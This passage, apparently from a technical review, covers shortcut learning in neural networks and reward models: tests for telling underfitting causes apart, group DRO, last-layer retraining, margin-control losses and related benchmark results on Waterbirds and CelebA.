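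A model can use context when it is available. In *AllotNet* (2026), Nowak trained a choice model on 98 million simulated decisions about humanitarian aid from people with different hidden values. The model combined eight sets of linear preferences, weighted by the information it had about each participant. It recovered the overall ranking of the criteria exactly but only partly recovered the hidden groups, scoring 0.67 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The planted preferences were linear, so recovering them does not show that the model could learn separate regions within one person's preferences.

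### Tests that tell the causes apart

Generating error-free labels from a known rule eliminates noise, hidden context and a wrong model of choice as possible causes of underfitting. If the network learns the two-region rule from these labels but not from a real rater's, one of those three is probably responsible. If it still fails, the cause must be the pairs, the network or the training.

The next step is to measure accuracy separately on short–middling and long–middling pairs, in both the training data and new data. Overall accuracy hides the difference. The causes predict different results:

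| Cause | Accuracy on short–middling training pairs | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Low | Removing the advantage of the simple score |
| Too few informative pairs | High, but low on new pairs | More pairs near the missed boundary |
| Label noise | Limited, as on long–middling pairs | More pairs, or several labels per pair |
| Network too small | Low | A wider network, or training all its layers |
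| Too little training | Low, but rising | Longer training |
| Wrong model of choice | Depends on how options are paired | A network that compares both options directly |
| Hidden context | Limited, because the labels conflict | Adding the context as an input |

Low training accuracy can occur because the network is too small, because training fails to find the solution, or because of a problem in the pairs or the loss. The developer therefore has to change width and training time separately. Both can also be checked by training the same network on direct labels, which mark each answer as liked or disliked. If the network then learns the rule, it is large enough and training can find the solution, so the problem is in the pairs or the loss.

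To test whether one score per answer is enough to predict people's choices, a developer can train a second network that takes both answers as input and predicts the winner without scoring either. If this network predicts new choices much better than the reward model does, one score per answer is probably too restrictive.

The simplest test for hidden context is to show the rater the same short–middling pair on several occasions. Rater A always chooses the short answer, while B and C change their minds. Noise can also cause such changes, but a ranking of three answers gives more information. Given one answer of each length, A always puts the middling one last and B always puts it second. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues more generally that three-way preferences are necessary when raters differ in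 ways the data do not record.

When new labels are unavailable, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method can help by estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. It detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness judgements in a dataset that mixed the two.

A test of the shortcut explanation should change how well the simple score works while keeping the evidence for the missing region fixed. A developer could keep 2,000 short–middling pairs in every training set and add between zero and 5,000 long–middling pairs. With none added, the rule is just "shorter is better". With 5,000, "longer is better" orders 71 per cent of the pairs correctly. Each run should start with a network that has already learned the rule from direct labels, and make the same number of passes through its data so that each short–middling pair is used equally often across runs.

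Suppose accuracy on the 2,000 pairs falls as the number of long–middling pairs increases. If it stays low after much longer training, the simple score is keeping the network from learning the harder part of the rule. If it recovers, the simple score only delays that learning. When the suspected shortcut is a separate feature, such as a polite tone, the developer can instead shuffle that feature across the training pairs and check whether the network then learns both regions of length.

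## Experiments that change the training to remove shortcuts

If changing one part of training removes a shortcut, that part affects whether the shortcut is used, but it wasn't necessarily the original cause. For example, adding images in which the shortcut fails would make any model less likely to use it, whether the model had learned it because it was simple or because it was reliable. Remedies that keep the data the same and change the loss, the network or the optimiser therefore give better evidence about mechanisms.

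### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers often test remedies on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it with 4,795 training images in four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

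A network that used only the background would classify 95 per cent of these images correctly and get every image in the two small groups wrong. The average doesn't show this failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the network classifies worst.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. It fitted every training image and reached 97.3 per cent average accuracy on new ones, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour and blond men are the smallest group, average accuracy was 94.8 per cent and worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent.

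### Training on the worst group

The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 per cent of the examples averaged in the ordinary training loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. Developers can use it only if they know the group of every training example.

Sagawa and colleagues tried both objectives with a normal penalty on large weights and with one at least a thousand times stronger. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images:

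| Dataset | Objective | Normal penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% |

On CelebA, neither group DRO nor the strong penalty helped by itself, but together they more than doubled worst-group accuracy. With the normal penalty, the network could memorise the rare examples, so its training loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had little loss left to reduce. The strong penalty prevented this memorisation. The network then fitted the rare examples poorly under ordinary training, but under group DRO it learned a rule that covered them. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the strong penalty.

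The strong-penalty runs on Waterbirds also suggest that ordinary training can underfit. Average training accuracy was 97.6 per cent with the ordinary objective and 99.1 per cent with group DRO, so the same network could represent a more accurate rule than the one it learned with the ordinary objective. The penalty may explain the difference, if the more accurate rule needed larger weights. On CelebA, by contrast, group DRO slightly lowered average training accuracy.

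### Larger networks and fewer examples

A simpler way to help rare groups is to reweight the loss so that every group counts equally. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that this works better in small networks. On CelebA, the narrowest network they tried misclassified 25.6 per cent of the group it did worst on. This worst-group error rose above 60 per cent in networks wide enough to fit all the training data, even though their average accuracy improved. Without reweighting, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

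Their explanation is that large networks tend to learn the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. They tested this on synthetic data with 3,000 examples, in which the shortcut disagreed with the label in 300. The core feature consisted of 100 numbers so noisy that even their average had the wrong sign about 16 per cent of the time. A network that relied on the core feature would therefore have to memorise about 480 examples, compared with 300 for one that relied on the shortcut.

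Reweighting does not change the number of examples that a model must memorise. In a linear classifier that can fit every example, it does not change the solution that gradient descent approaches either. Deleting examples changes the number because fewer remain to be fitted. If a developer keeps only 300 of the 2,700 examples that agree with the shortcut, a model that uses the shortcut must still memorise 300 examples, but one that uses the core feature must memorise only about 95.

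Sagawa and colleagues confirmed that deleting examples to balance the groups works on real images. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4 per cent of CelebA misclassified only 15.1 per cent of its worst group, and its average error was about the same as the small reweighted network's. The developer again needs group labels for the whole training set.

In the synthetic data, the shortcut and the core feature are equally simple to compute and differ only in noise and in how often they match the label. Network size can therefore affect reliance on a shortcut even when neither feature is simpler.

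### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the ordinary way, froze everything except this layer, and fitted a new one on a small held-out set with equally large groups. The table compares worst-group accuracy:

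| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. The method needs group labels only for the held-out set, and it nearly matches or beats group DRO on all four datasets.

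These results suggest that networks often represent the core feature but give it too little weight. In a more extreme test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on ordinary test images but 94 per cent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

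Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then tested whether group DRO teaches a network better features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 per cent with ordinary training and 90.6 per cent with group DRO. With new last layers, the ordinarily trained network reached 91.1 per cent and the group DRO network 90.0 per cent. Group DRO had apparently improved how the network weighted its features, not the features themselves. The researchers found the same pattern across six image and text datasets.

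However, the network may have learned to recognise birds entirely from its earlier training on ImageNet. When Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer, its worst-group accuracy was already 88.2 per cent. When they fine-tuned the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer, accuracy rose only to 92.9 per cent. High accuracy after retraining therefore does not show that a network learns the core feature while a shortcut is available. Fine-tuning improved the features more on the other datasets.

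Networks trained from scratch give better evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues used images that joined a simple digit to a harder picture, as Shah and colleagues had done with digits and vehicles. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of training images, a new last layer could classify the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer still did well if the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a vehicle. Features learned early can therefore keep a network from learning others, but mainly when the shortcut has no exceptions and the core feature is much harder to learn.

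Last-layer retraining also had only partial success on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer on the repainted images from the texture dispute, which raised a ResNet-50's shape score from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent. Training the whole network on those images gave a shape score of 81.4 per cent.

### Changing the loss

Spectral decoupling and related methods leave the training examples unchanged but discourage very large scores. Spectral decoupling adds (λ/2)*m*² to the cross-entropy loss, where *m* is the score. With λ = 0.1, the loss on an example is lowest at a score of about 1.6, so any feature that pushes the score above that raises the loss.

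In the crescents example from *Gradient Starvation*, this penalty restored the curved boundary when other forms of regularisation had not. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for group DRO. The CelebA version had four settings to tune, two for each hair colour.

A network trained with the penalty can still use the shortcut. In the same paper, the researchers tested the penalty on coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, although the researchers had tuned the method on the test conditions. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, the network still followed the colour, but with less confidence than an ordinary network. When both cues were present, the digit's shape usually outweighed the colour.

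Puli and colleagues explain the benefit differently. If a network relies on a shortcut, examples that agree with the shortcut get larger margins than examples that contradict it. Losses that favour equal margins therefore discourage the shortcut. One of their losses behaves like cross-entropy up to a chosen margin and then rises again. They prove that, in their linear task with more examples than input dimensions, a classifier can give every example the same positive margin only if it uses the core feature alone.

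They compared spectral decoupling and three such losses with ordinary training. In one comparison they used group labels to choose the settings, and in the other they used none. The table gives worst-group accuracy and, in the last row, the best of the four losses in each column:

| Method | Waterbirds, labels for tuning | Waterbirds, no labels | CelebA, labels for tuning | CelebA, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
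| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| Best margin control | 80.5% | 78.7% | 82.8% | 76.7% |

Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. It needs no group labels during training, but on CelebA it did worse than ordinary training when researchers tuned it without those labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) likewise reports that methods that infer the groups tend to perform worse than methods that use group labels.

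Each figure in the table averages only two runs, and ordinary training on CelebA varied by 9.4 points when tuned with labels. It averaged 72.8 per cent, far above the 40.4 per cent reported in *Gradient Starvation*, while spectral decoupling reached similar levels in both papers. Much of spectral decoupling's large gain in the earlier paper may therefore reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

Both gradient starvation and the preference for large margins predict that spectral decoupling will help, so its success doesn't show which theory is right either. Spectral decoupling also worked on Puli and colleagues' linear task, which violates an assumption of the gradient starvation theorem.

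Margin control has limits even in simple cases. In the linear classifier with features 4*y* and *y*, every example already has the same margin, so the penalty stops the weights from growing but leaves the ratio between the features' contributions at 16 to 1. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* proves that, in linear networks, the penalty also doesn't stop larger clusters from dominating. In a small test with a ReLU network, a strong penalty still left the boundary tilted towards the larger clusters.

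### Blocking the features that networks learn first

Another approach is to make networks use features they would normally ignore. Morwani and colleagues trained one network, removed the input directions it relied on, trained a second network on what remained, and combined the two. They report that the combination was much more robust to random noise in the images. But a network that resists noise may still do badly when a shortcut fails. Yunis's experiments come closer to testing this, since late networks in the series did begin to use the vehicles.

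In 2023, Tiwari and Shenoy introduced the feature sieve, which applies a similar idea within one network. A small extra classifier is trained to predict the label from an early layer. Training then alters that layer until the extra classifier can no longer tell the classes apart, which forces later layers to learn features that are harder to extract.

None of these methods requires researchers to know what the shortcut is. But they still have to decide how much to block or which network to trust, and the easiest feature to learn is sometimes the right one.

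### Optimisers, learning rates and weight decay

Evidence about the optimiser is harder to interpret. Changing the optimiser did not remove the shortcut in the crescents example or in the texture tasks of Şirin and colleagues.

Results on learning rates are mixed. Puli and colleagues got their best results on CelebA with a high rate and strong weight decay, but Suhail and Sethi found that higher rates made their white-patch shortcut worse. A fair comparison would have to stop the runs at the same training loss, since a higher learning rate also changes how far training gets.

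Izmailov and colleagues separated weight decay's effect on the features from its effect on the last layer. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting. With newly trained last layers, the same networks had the highest worst-group accuracy. Weight decay had helped by reducing the last layer's weight on the shortcut rather than by improving the features. Early stopping had a similar effect on networks trained with group DRO or reweighting.

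### When a stronger shortcut helps

Balancing the groups can also do harm. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right label, then tested the models on sequences where it was always wrong. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which a model got every test sequence right at some point in training:

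| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the larger model's success to "shortcut saturation". Once the model has learned the shortcut, the examples that agree with it produce little gradient, so the few that contradict it drive further learning. If the model follows the shortcut with 90 per cent confidence, each contradicting example produces a gradient nine times as large as each agreeing one. A model with a second layer may be able to use these larger gradients to learn the sum without first losing the shortcut.

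But the agreeing examples are also nine times as numerous, so the two totals are equal. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time cuts the gradient towards the core rule to about a third. The shortcut may therefore have helped here for another reason. To use it, a model has to learn which numbers are odd, which it also needs to know to work out whether the sum is odd. Learning the shortcut may thus be the first step of a staircase towards the core rule, whereas the shortcuts in Qiu and colleagues' data used separate bits. When the shortcut is right half the time, the model faces a plain parity problem with no easier part to learn first.

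Both explanations fit the results from a version with three classes, where guessing is right a third of the time. The shortcut was the remainder when the first number is divided by 3. The larger model succeeded in 93 per cent of runs when the shortcut was right 15 per cent of the time, in none when it was right 33 per cent of the time, and in 90 per cent when it was right 50 per cent of the time. A shortcut that is right only 15 per cent of the time still carries information about the label, because it is wrong more often than guessing would be.

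The benefit depends on the task. When the numbers only went up to 10, the larger model always succeeded on balanced data, so it did not need the shortcut. In a three-class version based on the largest number, the larger model succeeded in at most 27 per cent of runs, and a one-layer model did better. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs solved the original task, but 15 of those later went back to the shortcut. Chou and Hoang did not test group DRO or deleting examples, so their results do not show that either method is harmful on photographs, where networks can learn the core feature from balanced data.

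### What a developer has to know

| Remedy | Knowledge needed beforehand | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group of every training example | Several image and text benchmarks, by more than one team |
| Deleting examples to balance groups | Group of every training example | Waterbirds, CelebA and synthetic data |
| New last layer | Groups in a small held-out set | Six datasets in a follow-up by an overlapping team; partial success on ImageNet |
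| Spectral decoupling and margin control | None to train, but group labels improve tuning | CelebA by two teams; Waterbirds and CivilComments by one |
| Diverse networks | None to train, but some way to choose what to trust | Small networks and image benchmarks |
| Strengthening the shortcut | What the shortcut is and how often it works | Transformers with one or two layers |

Someone has to identify the shortcut before they can assign group labels. Tie training for reward models relaxes this requirement, since a judge only has to recognise when two answers are equally good. Even ImageNet, with about 1.2 million images, is much smaller than the training data of current language models, so success on these benchmarks is limited evidence about training at that scale.

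### Which ingredients mattered

The largest and most consistent gains come from methods that use group labels to give more influence to examples where the shortcut fails. These gains show that the shortcut depends on the correlation in the data. They are little evidence for or against simplicity bias, because a learner with no preference for simple rules would respond to balanced data in the same way.

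Changes to the loss are more informative about the mechanism. Margin control without group labels raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 10 points on unchanged data, so the usual loss contributes to the problem. But accuracy was still about 14 points lower than with a new last layer fitted on balanced data. The comparison is rough because the papers used different baselines, but limiting margins does not appear to be enough.

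Wider networks can memorise exceptions to a shortcut, pretraining can supply the core feature in advance, and changing the scale of the activation function can change which cue a network prefers. Izmailov and colleagues found no clear difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks across 78 models on Waterbirds. The evidence that the optimiser is a separate cause is the weakest, because changing the learning rate and weight decay also affects the margins, the size of the weights and how closely the network fits the data.
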